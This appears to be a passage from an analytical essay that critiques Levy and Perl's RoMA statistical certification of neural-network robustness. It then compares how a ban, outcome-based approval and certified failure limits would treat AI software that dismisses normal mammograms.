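Levy and Perl want a public authority to set an acceptable failure probability, δ, and a range of perturbations, ε. They compare this to a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents a society will tolerate in return for mobility. A laboratory would then estimate an upper bound on the failure rate, and the product would be approved only if that bound is no higher than δ. The test does not require the model's weights, and anyone could repeat it after an update.

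Their proposed tool, RoMA, works as follows:

1. It makes random perturbed copies of an input, within ε.
2. For each copy, it records the model's highest confidence in any wrong label.
3. It checks whether these values follow a bell curve and rescales them if they do not.
4. It uses the curve to calculate how often the wrong confidence would cross a set threshold.

An extension called gRoMA repeats this for many inputs of one category, averages the results and adds a margin for chance.

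The bell curve lets the tool estimate the probability of failures it has never observed. If the wrong confidence averages 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.05, a threshold of 0.50 is six standard deviations above the average, which a bell curve reaches about once in a billion times. But the highest value among 1,000 copies would be only about 0.36, so the estimate assumes that the curve keeps its shape far beyond the data. Testing whether the 1,000 values fit a bell curve cannot confirm this assumption.

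Levy and Perl cite results on the small ACAS Xu networks, where RoMA's estimates differed from exact calculations by less than 1% and took under 16 minutes instead of hours. That accuracy is useful for a limit of 5% but cannot support a limit of one in a billion. When a language model's input contains typing errors, the values often do not follow a bell curve, so the formal guarantee no longer holds. The authority may then narrow ε to a range where the values do follow a bell curve, but this risks choosing the safety claim to suit the test.

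The margin for chance is another obstacle. Levy and Perl use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the number of inputs needed. For the margin to be no larger than δ with 99% confidence, that number is

n = ln(100) / (2δ²)

With δ at 1%, n is about 23,000 inputs, which is feasible. For an automatic braking system, Levy and Perl adopt a δ of one in a billion from aviation, which raises n to about 2.3 × 10¹⁸. Counting failures directly would require about 4.6 billion inputs without a single failure, which is far fewer but still impractical. Levy and Perl present the braking system as a proof of concept and give no measured failure rate for it. Their certificate also excludes deliberate attacks.

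The proposal's main strength is that it forces an authority to decide in public how much failure is acceptable. The AI Act now leaves that choice largely to the provider. An authority could adopt this part of the proposal and simply count failures instead of using RoMA.

### Three decisions about one system

The main positions on unstable models lead to different decisions about software that marks mammograms as normal so that no radiologist reads them. Eisemann and colleagues studied a similar product, which tagged 56.7% of 461,818 examinations as normal, although radiologists still read them all.

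One position is to ban learned models from some functions until someone shows that they are stable. Stanovsky and colleagues go further, allowing no autonomous AI in medical devices, however well it performs on a benchmark. A regulator who agreed would refuse automatic dismissal but could allow the warnings, because a radiologist reads the images first. This would keep most of the possible gain in cancer detection but give up much of the saving in radiologists' time. A ban that lasted until stability was proved would have no foreseeable end, since verifiers cannot prove large image models stable across all their inputs.

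Another option is to accept a model if its measured outcomes are better than those of the human or classical alternative. Eisemann and colleagues found that radiologists detected 6.7 breast cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, with no increase in recalls. Radiologists chose when to use the software, so the groups may have differed despite statistical adjustment. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* reports early results from a randomised Swedish trial that also detected more cancers with AI, 6.1 per 1,000 women compared with 5.1, with 44.3% less reading work.

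A regulator who judges by outcomes would approve AI-supported reading, and might approve automatic dismissal after a trial. When Eisemann and colleagues recalculated their results as if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal, cancer detection was still 16.7% higher than without AI. But higher detection is not yet evidence that fewer women die. More than half of the extra cancers in their main result were an early form that had not spread into surrounding tissue, and the rise in invasive cancers, 0.4 per 1,000, could have been due to chance.

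Under statistical certification, whether the software passes depends on the limit the authority sets. Radiologists found 45 cancers among the 262,055 examinations that the software had tagged as normal, or 1.7 per 10,000. Allowing for chance, the true rate could be as high as about 2.3. The software would therefore pass if the limit were 3 missed cancers per 10,000 examinations tagged as normal, and fail if it were 1. The count leaves out cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed, so the authority would need to follow the women for longer. Levy and Perl's tool would measure how often random noise changes the tag, which would need a separate limit.

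None of these figures covers an intruder who alters images on a hospital's network. Under the ban, a radiologist would still look at the altered mammogram. Regulators who rely on outcomes or on a certified failure rate would have to add a search for worst-case alterations and decide what result is good enough when no one will review the image.
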